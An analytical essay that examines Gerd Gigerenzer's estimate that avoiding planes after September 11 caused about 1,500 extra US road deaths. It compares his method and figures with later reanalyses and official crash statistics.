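# Gerd Gigerenzer's estimate of extra road deaths after September 11

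## Why avoiding planes could cost lives on the road

On September 11, 2001, hijackers crashed four airliners in the United States, killing about 3,000 people. Many Americans stopped flying for a time afterwards. Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, argued that some of them drove instead and that the extra driving caused more road deaths. He analyzed the three months after the attacks in a short 2004 paper, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, and extended the analysis to a year and a half in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (2006). The later paper contains his best-known estimate, that about 1,500 people died on American roads because travellers were avoiding planes.

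Gigerenzer calls the immediate consequences of an attack its direct damage. Indirect damage is harm caused by people's reactions to the attack. After September 11, for example, airlines lost money because passengers were anxious, and tourism workers lost their jobs. In his view, people could in principle have prevented these losses. He asked whether the indirect damage also included deaths.

### Dread risks and why people avoid them

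A dread risk is a low-probability event that kills many people at once, such as a plane crash or a terrorist attack. People tend to avoid whatever they associate with such an event. They respond much less to dangers that kill as many people or more, but a few at a time. Gigerenzer gives the example of preventable medical errors in American hospitals, which killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year by the estimate he used. Few people would avoid hospitals even after learning this. In a later essay, *Fear Of Dread Risks* (2015), he cited a newer estimate of 440,000 a year and described the fear more narrowly, as a fear of dying suddenly together with many others.

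The hospital example is an imperfect match because a sick person who avoids hospital goes without treatment, while a traveller who avoids flying can often drive instead. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic (2013) make a cleaner comparison between one event that kills 100 people at once and another that kills 10 people a year for ten years. People fear the single event more, although the death toll is the same.

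Gigerenzer discusses three possible reasons for avoiding planes. The first is evolved preparedness. Humans may have evolved to learn from a single experience to avoid anything that kills many people at once, because our ancestors lived in small bands that might have become too small to survive if they lost many members in a day. The second is poor information, since few people know how the risks of driving and flying compare. The third is a sense of control, which drivers have and airline passengers lack. Gigerenzer thinks there is some truth in each reason but that none is enough by itself. He questions the control explanation because front-seat passengers have little control over the car but usually feel little fear.

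In *Do We Fear the Right Things?* (2001), David Myers, a psychologist at Hope College in Michigan, also argues that people fear what their ancestry has prepared them to fear and what they can't control. He adds that they fear immediate dangers and those that come easily to mind. The danger of a flight is concentrated in takeoff and landing, and images of a plane hitting the World Trade Center are hard to forget. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk perception, told Science News for *9/11's Fatal Road Toll* that people judge risks by their emotional reactions and so overestimate the chance that a frightening event will happen again.

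Researchers have since tried hardest to test the preparedness explanation. In *The Risks We Dread*, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012) reasoned that if the fear comes from the danger of losing one's group, it should stop growing once the toll reaches the size of a group. They told people that a disease, a factory accident or an earthquake would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked them to rate their fear from 0 to 10. Among 83 Spanish students, the average rating was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, and practically the same for 1,000 as for 100. Among Americans who named the number of deaths that would frighten them most, the median answer was 100. If that is right, the deaths in one airliner crash are about enough to produce the full effect. The samples were small, though, and the two psychologists acknowledge that the pattern fits a learned fear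 as well as an inherited one.

There is also a disagreement about whether the fear is a mistake at all. Bodemer and colleagues argue that it is not, because a population that loses many young people at once also loses their future children sooner, and so forgoes more years of life than one that suffers the same deaths gradually. McNamara, Dall and Houston (2025), in *Scales of risk and adaptive 'dread'*, reply that this counts people when evolution works on genes. In their model a gene affects how much risk its carriers take. Its long-run success depends on the average growth of the logarithm of the number of carriers, because losses compound. A catastrophe that kills a proportion *p* of the carriers at once therefore does more harm to the gene than the same number of separate deaths, by a factor of

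α = −ln(1 − *p*) / *p*

If a catastrophe kills 60 percent of the carriers, α is about 1.5, so each death counts as much as one and a half ordinary deaths. If *p* is small, α is almost exactly 1. The September 11 attacks killed roughly one American in 100,000, so α exceeds 1 by about five parts in a million. The model may therefore explain why people have the fear, but it gives a modern traveller no reason to prefer the car. McNamara and colleagues agree that this preference is not rational today.

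### The dread hypothesis

Gigerenzer says he is trying to show the effects that avoiding dread risks can have, not to explain why people avoid them. What he calls the dread hypothesis is that after the attacks Americans flew less, some of those who did not fly drove instead, and more people therefore died on the road.

Each link can fail separately, so each needs its own evidence. A drop in flying should appear in the airlines' passenger miles, which are the distance flown multiplied by the number of paying passengers. Extra driving should appear in vehicle miles, the total distance all vehicles travel, which the Federal Highway Administration estimates every month. Extra deaths should appear in the federal records of fatal crashes.

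The link between flying less and driving more is the hardest to check, because nobody recorded how many travellers made trips by car that they would otherwise have made by plane. People could also stay at home or take a bus. In *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills* (2004), Myers quotes a cousin in Baltimore who planned to go to California by Greyhound bus, on the theory that al-Qaeda was less likely to attack one. A fall in air travel therefore does not show that people drove more, and a rise in road deaths could have causes unrelated to flying.

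Myers estimated the extra road deaths before there were any data to test his reasoning. In his 2001 essay, published late that year as a column for the American Psychological Society, he supposed that Americans would fly 20 percent less and drive half of the miles they no longer flew. According to his notes, Americans flew 692 billion miles a year, so half of a 20 percent cut came to about 69 billion miles. They already travelled about 3,400 billion miles a year by road, so this would add 2 percent. Some 40,000 people a year died in vehicle accidents, so Myers forecast that 2 percent more road travel would lead to 800 extra deaths in the following year, about three times the number who died on the four planes.

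Myers assumed in his forecast that people would drive half of the unflown miles, but he had no evidence that the share would be half rather than a tenth or nearly all. He also assumed that the new driving would be as deadly as American driving in general, although people who drive instead of flying mostly use long-distance highways, which are safer than other roads.

### How much more dangerous is driving?

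Gigerenzer took his comparison of the risks of flying and driving from Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (American Scientist, 2003), which also addressed the difference between roads. Sivak and Flannagan started by observing that the risk of a flight hardly depends on its length. A Boeing study found that 95 percent of airline deaths worldwide between 1991 and 2000 happened during takeoff and climb or descent and landing. A passenger's risk therefore depends on the number of flights, while a driver's risk grows with distance.

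For flying, they used the domestic flights of ten major American airlines from 1992 through 2001. In those ten years 433 passengers died, on 54,061,237 nonstop flights that carried an average of 101.9 passengers each:

433 / (54,061,237 × 101.9) = 78.6 deaths per billion passengers on a nonstop flight

For driving, they counted only drivers, and only on rural interstates, which are the safest roads and the ones most likely to replace a flight. In 2000, 1,511 drivers of cars, vans and other light vehicles died there over 345 billion kilometres:

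1,511 / 345 billion km = 4.4 driver deaths per billion kilometres

A nonstop flight carried a risk of 78.6 deaths per billion trips, and driving carried a risk of 4.4 deaths per billion kilometres, so the two are equally risky at a distance of about 18 kilometres. For a flight with one stop, that distance doubles to 36 kilometres. Hardly anyone flies that short a distance, so on these figures flying is safer whenever it is a realistic option. The average nonstop flight covered 1,157 kilometres. Driving that far carried a risk of 5,091 deaths per billion trips, about 65 times the risk of the flight.

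Eighteen kilometres is a little over 11 miles, hence Gigerenzer's statement that driving 12 miles is about as likely to kill a person as a nonstop flight, say from Boston to Los Angeles. He adds that a traveller who reaches the airport safely by car may already have survived the most dangerous part of the trip. He doesn't mention here that the figure is for an average driver on a rural interstate. The distance would be shorter on more dangerous roads and longer, possibly much longer, for a careful driver.

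A decade before the attacks, risk analysts disagreed about whether flying was safer than driving for careful drivers. Evans, Frick and Schwing (1990), in *Is It Safer to Fly or Drive?*, calculated that a sober 40-year-old wearing a seat belt in a heavy car was slightly less likely to die in 600 miles of rural interstate driving than on an airline trip of the same length. An intoxicated 18-year-old man without a belt, in a light car, had more than 1,000 times that driver's risk. They also found that, for drivers of the same ages as airline passengers, the drive to the airport was not the most dangerous part of the trip, as the saying claims. Sivak, Weintraub and Flannagan (1991), in *Nonstop Flying Is Safer Than Driving*, replied that flying was always safer for average and high-risk drivers, but found that for low-risk drivers it was safer only on trips longer than 303 miles. These differences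 matter for the dread hypothesis because the people who gave up flying after September 11 were not a random sample of motorists. If they were older and more sober than most, their extra driving was less deadly than the average figures imply.

Sivak and Flannagan's figure for the risk of flying already includes the September 11 attacks, since 232 of the 433 deaths it counts were passengers on the hijacked planes. Without those deaths, the risk of a flight falls to about 36 per billion and the equal-risk distance to about 8 kilometres. Nobody could say in late 2001 how often such attacks would happen in future, so the two researchers calculated how many it would take to make flying as dangerous as driving. There would have had to be 28,046 deaths from flying over the ten years. Subtracting the 201 people who died in other accidents and dividing by 232 gives 120 disasters on the scale of September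 11, or one a month.

No such run of monthly crashes followed. An airliner did crash at Rockaway Beach in New York in November 2001, killing everyone on board, so Gigerenzer went too far when he wrote in 2015 that the United States had no deadly airline accident for some years after the attacks. Flying has become safer since. Sivak and Flannagan's figure works out at one death for every 13 million passengers. For 2018 to 2022, the risk in a group of countries that includes the United States was about one in 80 million, according to the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*.

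For any one traveller, the difference in risk between driving and flying is still very small. Replacing an average nonstop flight with a drive of the same length adds about one chance in 200,000 of dying, so a million such replacements would kill about five drivers. Hundreds of deaths would take an enormous amount of new driving. Myers's 69 billion miles would be enough, but at Sivak and Flannagan's rate for rural interstates, they would lead to about 490 deaths rather than Myers's 800. His figure is higher partly because he used the death rate for all roads, and partly because he counted everyone who dies in traffic, including pedestrians, while Sivak and Flannagan counted only drivers.

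## How Gigerenzer counted the extra deaths

Gigerenzer compared national totals for the miles Americans flew, the miles they drove and the number of fatal crashes in each month after the attacks with totals for the same months in earlier years. He used routine statistics and did not survey travellers or examine individual crashes. The crash counts come from the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a database that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) keeps.

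### The first estimate

In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, Gigerenzer had data only for October, November and December 2001. Domestic air passenger miles fell by about 16 percent from the year before, according to an article in The Independent quoted in the blog post *Our skewed perceptions of risk*. Americans drove 2.9 percent more than in the same months of 2000, compared with an increase of only 0.9 percent from January to August. Science News reported that 353 more people died in car crashes than the 1996–2000 average for those three months.

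The 353 extra deaths were a rise of about 3 percent. *Trend and Pattern Analysis of Highway Crash Fatality By Month and Day* (Liu, Chen and Utter, 2005) lists an average of about 10,900 road deaths for the last three months of each year from 1998 to 2002. The Independent's figure of 8 percent must be a mistake. Even so, as Gigerenzer pointed out, 353 is more than the number of people who died on the four planes. He could not tell from three months of data whether the surplus would go away, as it should if fear had caused it.

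### Less flying, more driving

Gigerenzer's 2006 paper covers 18 months, but its air travel figures stop in December 2001, before most of the deaths he counts. It reports that passenger miles were 20 percent lower in October 2001 than a year earlier, 17 percent lower in November and 12 percent lower in December. In early 2003, Sivak and Flannagan wrote in American Scientist that many people still avoided flying, but the only figure they give is an 18 percent fall in the number of passengers in the last quarter of 2001.

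For driving, Gigerenzer set three conditions. Vehicle miles had to rise suddenly after the attacks, compared with the same months a year earlier. They must not have risen in the same way beforehand. And the increase had to fade eventually, as people stopped thinking about the pictures of the attacks.

He also looked separately at rural interstates, where driving in place of flying should increase traffic more than on city streets. If people were only commuting or shopping more, there would be no reason to expect a larger increase on rural interstates. The table gives the average increase in vehicle miles compared with the same months a year earlier.

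| Period | All roads | Rural interstates |
|---|---|---|
| January–August 2001 | 0.9% | 1% |
| October–December 2001 | 2.8% | 5.2% |
| January–March 2002 | 3.1% | 3.7% |
| April–September 2002 | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| October 2002–March 2003 | 0.5% | −0.2% |

The first two conditions hold. Growth in driving tripled across all roads and rose fivefold on rural interstates, and neither figure had been unusually high before September. The amounts are also plausible, at least for 2001. If Americans normally flew 692 billion miles a year, the figure Myers used, a 16 percent drop over three months comes to about 28 billion passenger miles. The extra growth in driving over the same months was about 13 billion vehicle miles. Even though cars often carry more than one person, replacement trips could account for all of the extra driving without everyone who stopped flying driving instead.

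From April 2002, traffic on rural interstates grew more slowly than traffic in general, the opposite of what Gigerenzer predicted. Averaged over the whole year after the attacks, rural interstate traffic still grew faster, at about 3.3 percent against 2.9 percent, but only because of the first six months.

The third condition also has a problem. Gigerenzer takes the drop in growth to 0.5 percent as a sign that traffic had returned to normal after a year. But from October 2002 onwards, he compares each month with one that also came after the attacks, when traffic was already heavy. If people had started driving 2 percent more in October 2001 and never stopped, the growth rate would still have fallen 12 months later. Combined, his percentages show that Americans drove about 3.5 percent more in the six months from October 2002 than in the same six months two years earlier. Two years of growth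 at 0.9 percent would have given 1.8 percent. If 0.9 percent was the normal rate, most of the extra traffic was still there.

### From crashes to deaths

Liu and colleagues found that road deaths are lowest in January and February and highest in July and August, so comparing the months after the attacks with the months just before would be misleading. Gigerenzer therefore gave each calendar month its own baseline, the average number of fatal crashes in that month from 1996 to 2000. These baselines ranged from about 2,500 in February to about 3,500 in August.

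This baseline had been steady. The largest deviation from it in the five years was, averaged over the calendar months, about 115 crashes, or 3 to 4 percent. From January to August 2001 there were on average nine more crashes a month than the baseline, and every month stayed within the range of the previous five years. Gigerenzer added these nine to the baseline, so that he would not blame the attacks for an increase that had begun before them:

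monthly surplus = fatal crashes − (1996–2000 average for that month + 9)

He left out September 2001 and added up the surpluses for the next 12 months. There were 317 extra crashes from October to December 2001 and 1,188 from January to September 2002. Since more than one person can die in a crash, he then multiplied by 1.06, which he gives as the number of deaths per fatal crash in both years:

317 + 1,188 = 1,505 extra fatal crashes

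1,505 × 1.06 = 1,595 extra deaths

The ratio of 1.06 deaths per fatal crash seems too low. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2001* lists 42,116 deaths in 37,795 fatal crashes, or 1.11 deaths per crash. At that ratio, 1,505 crashes come to about 1,680 deaths. The 317 crashes of late 2001 come to 353 deaths, the number in the 2004 paper, so Gigerenzer probably used the higher ratio there. The error makes his estimate about 5 percent too small, which matters much less than the choice of baseline.

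The surplus over these 12 months averaged about 125 crashes a month, not much more than the largest deviations in the years before the attacks, so one such month would hardly have attracted attention. Gigerenzer relies instead on the fact that all 12 months were above the baseline and most were above the highest value of the previous five years. If each month were equally likely to fall above or below its baseline, independently of the others, all 12 would fall above it by chance about once in 4,096 tries. But months are not independent, because a growing economy, for example, can put more cars on the road for a whole year and raise the count in every month. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) point out in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that Gigerenzer did not report a significance test in either paper.

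Gigerenzer reports that crashes returned to the baseline after September 2002. This comparison avoids the year-on-year problem because the baseline is a fixed average from before the attacks. But the return does not seem to have lasted. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Motor Vehicle Safety Data* (2014), annual road deaths average 41,848 for 1996 to 2000. They were 1,157 above that average in 2002, 1,036 above in 2003 and 988 above in 2004. On Gigerenzer's account, the effect of the attacks was over by 2003, so something else must have kept deaths high in 2003 and 2004, and it may already have been adding to them in 2002.

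The extra driving is also too small to explain the whole surplus. Vehicle miles grew by about 2 percentage points more in the year after the attacks than they had before. Americans drove 2,781 billion miles in 2001, according to NHTSA, and 1.51 people died for every 100 million of them. So the extra driving would be expected to cause:

2% × 2,781 billion miles × 1.51 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 840 deaths

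Myers had assumed the same 2 percent when he forecast 800 deaths. Gigerenzer's count of 1,595 is nearly twice as high. The extra driving would explain even fewer of those deaths if much of it was on rural interstates, which are safer per mile than the average road. Either driving itself became more dangerous after the attacks, or the attacks did not cause some of the deaths he counted.

### Why the numbers vary between sources

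Gigerenzer estimates 1,595 extra deaths in the body of his 2006 paper but 1,500 in the abstract, and people usually repeat the lower number. He doesn't explain the difference. He may have rounded down out of caution, or he may have rounded the number of crashes, 1,505, instead of the number of deaths. Other accounts round 1,595 up to 1,600. All three figures refer to the same 12 months and the same calculation. The 353 deaths in the 2004 paper are an earlier count for the first three of those months, so adding them to the total would count those months twice.

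Counts of the people who died on the planes also vary, mostly because some include the hijackers or the crew and others don't. iMediaEthics' *Are September 11 Hijackers Counted As Victims?* goes through the figures in the 9/11 Commission's report. The four planes carried 232 passengers, including the 19 hijackers, and 33 crew. Of these 265 people, 246 were victims. The 232 in Sivak and Flannagan's risk calculation therefore includes the hijackers.

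In 2006 Gigerenzer gave 256 as the number of passengers. CNN articles used the same number in 2004, and iMediaEthics showed that they had left out nine of the hijackers and counted the other ten as victims. The number also includes the crew. Gigerenzer doesn't say where he got the figure.

Reports of the 2004 paper give 266 deaths aboard the planes, one more than the official total of 265, which *Calculating Fatalities Resulting from the September 11, 2001, Terrorist Attacks* describes as conclusive. Myers had already used 266 in 2001. The extra person may come from United Flight 93, since Johnston's Archive's *Database of terrorist attacks and related events* lists 45 people aboard that plane and the official total allows for 44. These differences have little effect on Gigerenzer's comparison, since his 1,595 road deaths are about six times any of these totals, or nearly seven times the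 lowest.

### Were the victims people who had given up flying?

Gigerenzer writes that the 1,500 died while trying to avoid the fate of the passengers on the four planes. He had no data on why these people were on the road, and inferred it from the timing and from the growth of traffic on rural interstates. But his death count covers all roads and all victims, including pedestrians and cyclists. He checked whether the extra driving was on the roads people would use instead of flying, but he did not check whether the extra deaths were.

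Oliver Kuss raised this objection to the 2004 paper in a comment titled *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?* An ecological fallacy is a mistaken conclusion about individuals drawn from totals for their group. Nationally, flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but this could have happened even if nobody who gave up a flight died in a crash. Kuss argues that only an analysis of the individual deaths could show that people driving instead of flying had caused the increase. Gigerenzer used national totals again in 2006, so the objection applies to the larger estimate too.

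National totals can't show whether the people who died were frightened flyers. This is mainly a problem for how Gigerenzer words his conclusion, because the dread hypothesis could be true even if the victims were other people. If a family drives to Florida instead of flying and causes a crash that kills someone else, that death is still a consequence of the attacks. The hypothesis does require that the extra deaths would not have happened without the extra driving. National totals can't establish this either, because anything else that changed in late 2001 would also affect them. Gigerenzer partly concedes the point, stressing that his number is an estimate because a study that is not an experiment cannot control for every alternative explanation.

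Individual crash records include the type of road, the victim's age and whether a driver had been drinking, so a researcher can check whether the extra deaths look like deaths on long trips. But the records don't show whether anyone in the car would otherwise have flown.

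## Other analyses of the American data

Several researchers have reanalyzed the federal records that Gigerenzer used. Their counts of extra deaths in the last three months of 2001 differ by a factor of three, and some doubt that the deaths had much to do with people giving up flights.

### How many extra deaths?

In 2004, Sivak and Flannagan measured how road deaths had changed between the first eight months of 2000 and the same months of 2001, projected the same change for the rest of the year, and compared the projection with the actual deaths. According to the University of Michigan's *Roadway deaths up after 9/11 due largely to local driving* (2004), 1,018 more people died from October to December 2001 than they had projected, a difference of 9 percent. Gigerenzer's estimate for the same months was 353 extra deaths.

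Both counts cover the same deaths, so the difference must come from the baseline. Sivak and Flannagan must have expected about 650 fewer deaths than the 1996–2000 average, although fatal crashes in the first eight months of 2001 were almost exactly at that average. This is probably because their projection starts from the last three months of 2000, which were unusually safe. In those months, deaths per mile driven in the average state were 5.4 percent lower than a year earlier. Part of the 1,018 extra deaths may therefore be a return to normal.

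Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon of Cornell University got a similar result in 2009 with a regression on monthly deaths. They estimated that the response to the attacks killed 327 people a month in late 2001, or about 980 in three months, and as many as 2,300 in all. In simplified form, their model is:

deaths in a month = year effect + 327 × (0 before the attacks, 1 after) + effects of weather, road conditions and other factors

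The year effect is a number that the model adds to every month of a year, to allow for whatever made that year better or worse than others. Only 2001 has months both before and after the attacks, so the estimate of 327 comes from comparing late 2001 with earlier 2001. Every month of 2002 and 2003 came after the attacks, so for those years the regression can't separate a continuing effect of the attacks from a bad year with some other cause.

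The three researchers show this in a footnote. If they assume that the effect ended in December 2001, they get the same 327 for late 2001, and the year effects for 2002 and 2003 each rise by 327. The total of 2,300 therefore depends on an assumption about what 2002 would have been like without the attacks, so it is much less certain than the monthly figure. An early draft put the toll at 1,200, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Fear of Flying Leads to More Driving Deaths* (2005).

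Blalock told the newspaper that the most important step was to compare private with commercial vehicles. Only deaths involving private vehicles rose. Bad weather or bad roads would have killed truck drivers too, so this is good evidence against those explanations. It is weaker evidence against others. A slow economy, for example, can reduce trucking without reducing family trips.

Deonandan and Backwell (2011) found no rise in deaths, but they looked only at the days from September 12 to the end of the month, in 2000, 2001 and 2002. They call this 20 days, but it is 19. About 2,200 people die on American roads in 19 average days. A 3 percent rise, as Gigerenzer found for the following three months, would add about 65 deaths, and two such periods can easily differ by that much by chance. A rise as large as the Cornell estimate would have been easier to see. But the government had grounded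 all commercial flights for roughly the first two days, so these weeks are a poor guide to what people chose to do later.

They did find more minor injuries in 2001 than in 2000, both nationally and in New York State. But their database covers only fatal crashes, so this is weak evidence about road injuries in general.

Two of their criticisms of Gigerenzer are mistaken. They object that the first 11 days of September came before the attacks, but he started counting in October 2001. They also write that he ignored seasonal differences, but he compared each month with the same month in earlier years. Their third objection, that national totals hide differences between states, is fair.

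### Did Americans drive more than usual?

Gigerenzer's case for extra driving depends on the contrast between growth of 0.9 percent in January–August 2001 and 2.9 percent in October–December. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, replied that the 2.9 percent growth was not unusual. Ayton and colleagues report that from 1970 through 2004, monthly driving was on average 2.91 percent higher than in the same month a year before. Su's team also found no significant difference between the miles driven in the last three months of 2001 and in the same months of 1999 and 2000. They concluded that a switch to driving could not explain any change in road deaths.

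An average that goes back to 1970 probably overstates normal growth for 2001, because growth had been slowing. Annual totals from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) rose 3.0 percent in 1998, 2.4 percent in 1999 and 2.1 percent in 2000. The 0.9 percent figure may be too low, since it comes from only eight months. If normal growth was about 2 percent, the extra driving after the attacks was around half of what Gigerenzer's comparison implies.

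Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered Su's team in 2012 with data from all 50 states and Washington, D.C. In the average state, people drove 27.2 more miles a month per inhabitant in the last three months of 2001 than a year earlier. The average increase for the same months in the previous five years was 9.9 miles. In 36 of the 51 places, the 2001 increase was larger than the local average for those earlier years, and nothing similar had happened between January and August. This is a better answer to the trend objection than the national percentages, because it compares growth in 2001 with growth in earlier years.

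Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer also pointed out that Su's test of miles driven used only nine monthly figures, three from each of three years. They calculated that such a test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Su's team observed. They derived that percentage from the original test result, so it isn't separate evidence that driving rose, but nine figures are too few to rule out an increase.

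The evidence for some extra driving in late 2001 is therefore fairly good, but the amount is uncertain. All of these comparisons cover only three of the 12 months in which Gigerenzer counted deaths. Driving grew by 2.1 percent in 2002 as a whole, the same as in 2000, but that figure includes the last months of 2002, when growth had already fallen.

### Were people driving instead of flying?

Sivak and Flannagan found that local roads accounted for 45 percent of the increase in deaths. Long-distance highways did not account for most of it, although they should have if people had simply made their usual long trips by car. On rural interstates, traffic was 4 percent higher than Sivak and Flannagan had projected, and deaths were only 1 percent higher. In 2000, 1,511 drivers of light vehicles died on rural interstates, or about 380 in an average three months, so a 1 percent increase is about four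 drivers. Even with passengers included, this can't be a large part of any of the estimates.

Pedestrians and cyclists also made up a disproportionate share of the extra deaths, and deaths of drivers did not rise more than deaths of passengers. Business travellers who drive instead of flying usually drive alone, so if many had done so, driver deaths should have risen more than passenger deaths. Sivak and Flannagan suggested that people had instead taken leisure trips with their families.

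The Cornell researchers found that out-of-state deaths rose more than deaths in people's home states, which fits an increase in long trips better. Both findings can be true, because a visitor from another state can die on a local road. For example, a family might give up a flight to Florida and drive to a lake in the next state, where most of their driving would be on small roads. If they died in a crash there, their deaths would still be indirect damage from the attacks. But this is not quite substitution, since they would not have flown to the lake, and the comparison of a flight with a drive of the same length would no longer apply.

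Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer looked for substitution by comparing states. They expected driving to rise most where people were most afraid and where driving was easiest. They had no direct measure of fear, so they used proximity to New York City, where a survey had found the strongest stress reactions. For driving opportunity they used highway miles per inhabitant. In a regression with both, the standardized coefficient was 0.59 for highway miles and 0.40 for proximity. Among states equally far from New York, one standard deviation more highway miles per inhabitant was associated with an increase in driving that was 0.59 standard deviations larger.

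Only rural highway miles predicted more driving when analyzed separately from urban ones, as one would expect if people were making long trips. Registered cars per inhabitant had almost the same correlation with increased driving as highway miles did.

The connection with deaths is weaker. Across states, changes in miles driven and changes in deaths had a correlation of 0.42, so differences in driving account for about 18 percent of the variation in deaths. States with more highway per inhabitant did not have clearly larger increases in deaths (the correlation was 0.19). The analysis also gives Wyoming the same weight as California and measures changes from the unusually safe last quarter of 2000. It supports the idea that people drove more where driving was easy, but it can't establish how many of them were driving instead of flying.

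### Stress and more dangerous driving

Su's team proposed that the attacks made people drive less safely, rather than drive more. When they divided the country into three regions, deaths rose significantly only in the Northeast, the region closest to the World Trade Center. Deaths also rose significantly in New York State. The team found no matching rise in miles driven in the Northeast, but fatal accidents in which police had issued a citation for alcohol or drugs increased there. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, the rate of such accidents rose by 100 percentage points from the year before, which presumably means it doubled.

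On this account, people who had never intended to fly may have died because they, or other drivers, were distressed or drunk. Ayton and colleagues point out that the distinction matters for prevention. Telling people that flying is safer than driving might change how they travel, but it would not help a driver who can't concentrate.

The regional pattern is less clear than it first seems. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's map shows substantial increases in deaths in many states far from New York, particularly in the Midwest. Across all states, proximity to New York was barely correlated with the change in deaths. Citations also depend partly on how strictly police enforce the law.

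Even so, driving seems to have become more dangerous. In Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer's own data, deaths per mile driven rose by 4.2 percent on average in the last three months of 2001, and by 10.7 percent in the Northeast. Part of the rise may again be the rebound from late 2000, but the difference between the Northeast and the rest of the country is what one would expect if Su's explanation were right.

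Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon tried to separate the two effects. They compared a 4.8 percent increase in miles driven with an 8.5 percent increase in deaths:

(4.8 / 8.5) × 327 ≈ 185 deaths a month

If deaths rise in proportion to miles, more driving would thus explain about 185 of the 327 monthly deaths. Stress may help explain the other 142. The additional trips may also have been more dangerous than ordinary ones, for instance because people were tired or did not know the roads.

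### Fear or airport security?

People may also have flown less because flying had become more of a hassle. Passengers had to arrive as much as two hours early, and after a man tried to light a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, they had to take off their shoes. Simon told The Cornell Daily Sun that he and his colleagues could not tell at all whether people drove because of fear or because of the inconvenience of security. Travellers who drove to avoid queues would add to road deaths just as frightened ones would, but the dread hypothesis would not explain why they drove.

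Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2007), in *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures*, isolated the effect of screening all checked bags. Airports introduced this screening at different times, so they could compare airports that already had it with those that did not. They also used connecting passengers as a control, because these passengers board the same flights but don't go through security again. Screening reduced the number of passengers starting their journey at an airport by about 6 percent, and by 9 percent at the 50 busiest airports. It had no effect on the number of connecting passengers. For trips of less than 500 miles, which are the easiest to drive instead, the reduction at the busiest airports was about 16 percent.

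They then estimated how many people this killed on the road in the last three months of 2002. Screening had prevented about 3.2 million trips, each of which would have involved 2.7 boardings on average, and they assumed 15 extra road deaths for every million boardings lost:

3.2 million × 2.7 × 15 per million ≈ 129 deaths

The finding about passengers is convincing, but the death toll is much less so. The figure of 15 deaths comes from their own analysis of the period after September 11, so it includes any deaths from stress or other causes. It is also about three times the risk that Sivak and Flannagan calculated for driving the length of an average nonstop flight. Gigerenzer also found that fatal crashes were back at the baseline in those same months.

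Most of the large airports started baggage screening between September 2002 and the end of that year, when Gigerenzer's 12-month period was over or nearly over. Only the earlier delays could have contributed to the deaths he counted, and the study does not measure their effect.

Ito and Lee (2003), in *Assessing the Impact of the September 11 Terrorist Attacks*, separated a brief shock to air travel from a lasting one. After controlling for unemployment, the seasons and other influences, they found an initial drop of more than 30 percent, most of which disappeared within five months, and a further drop of 7.4 percent that remained in November 2003. They attribute the brief drop to panic and the shutdown of airspace, and think the lasting one reflects both inconvenience and continuing fear.

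Air travel fell most on short trips. Between the year ending in June 2001 and the year ending in June 2003, the number of passengers fell by 26 percent on trips under 250 miles and by about 1 percent on trips over 2,500 miles. This makes it plausible that many people drove instead, since few would drive across the continent. It also means that each abandoned flight led to relatively little driving. If flying less causes more road deaths, the lasting fall is a problem for Gigerenzer's account, because he found that crashes had returned to the baseline while air travel was still depressed.

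### Two checks from official totals

The following two checks are the author's own calculations, and neither comes from the studies above. One asks whether Americans gave up enough flying to account for Gigerenzer's 1,595 deaths. The monthly series in FRED's *Revenue Passenger Miles for U.S. Air Carrier Domestic, Scheduled Passenger Flights* adds up to 504.6 billion passenger miles for the 12 months before September 2001 and 454.9 billion for October 2001 to September 2002. The difference is 49.7 billion. Suppose that people drove every one of these miles, that everyone drove alone, and that the driving was as deadly as American driving in general, at FHWA's rate of 1.51 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles:

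49.7 billion miles × 1.51 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 750 deaths

This estimate is less than half of Gigerenzer's 1,595, even though most of its assumptions push it up. Some people stayed at home, many shared a car, and rural interstates are safer than other roads. Other factors could make the estimate too low, because roads are less direct than flight paths and air travel might have grown without the attacks. But to reach 1,595 deaths at the same rate per mile, people would have had to drive about 106 billion extra miles, more than twice the number they stopped flying.

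From October to December 2001, air passenger miles were 20.2 billion lower than a year earlier. If people had driven all those miles instead, there would have been about 305 extra deaths, slightly fewer than Gigerenzer's estimate of 353. The estimates of about 1,000 are more than three times the 305 figure, so people driving instead of flying can't explain most of those deaths. The 4.8 percent increase in driving that the Cornell researchers used comes to more than 30 billion vehicle miles in three months, well above the drop in air passenger miles.

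The other check is whether fatal crashes, which Gigerenzer counted, stayed above their 1996–2000 average after 2002, as road deaths did. The table shows NHTSA's yearly crash counts alongside federal counts of deaths. It lists motorcyclist deaths separately because few people would ride a motorcycle instead of flying.

| Year | Fatal crashes | All road deaths | Motorcyclists | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
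| 1996–2000 average | 37,318 | 41,848 | 2,390 | 39,458 |
| 2000 | 37,526 | 41,945 | 2,897 | 39,048 |
| 2001 | 37,862 | 42,196 | 3,197 | 38,999 |
| 2002 | 38,491 | 43,005 | 3,270 | 39,735 |
| 2003 | 38,477 | 42,884 | 3,714 | 39,170 |
| 2004 | 38,444 | 42,836 | 4,028 | 38,808 |

Fatal crashes dropped at the end of 2002, as Gigerenzer said, but the drop was temporary. Subtracting his figures for January to September from the annual total leaves the last three months of 2002 slightly below average. The annual total was 1,126 above the average in 2004, reached 39,252 in 2005 and came back to within about 100 of the average only in 2007.

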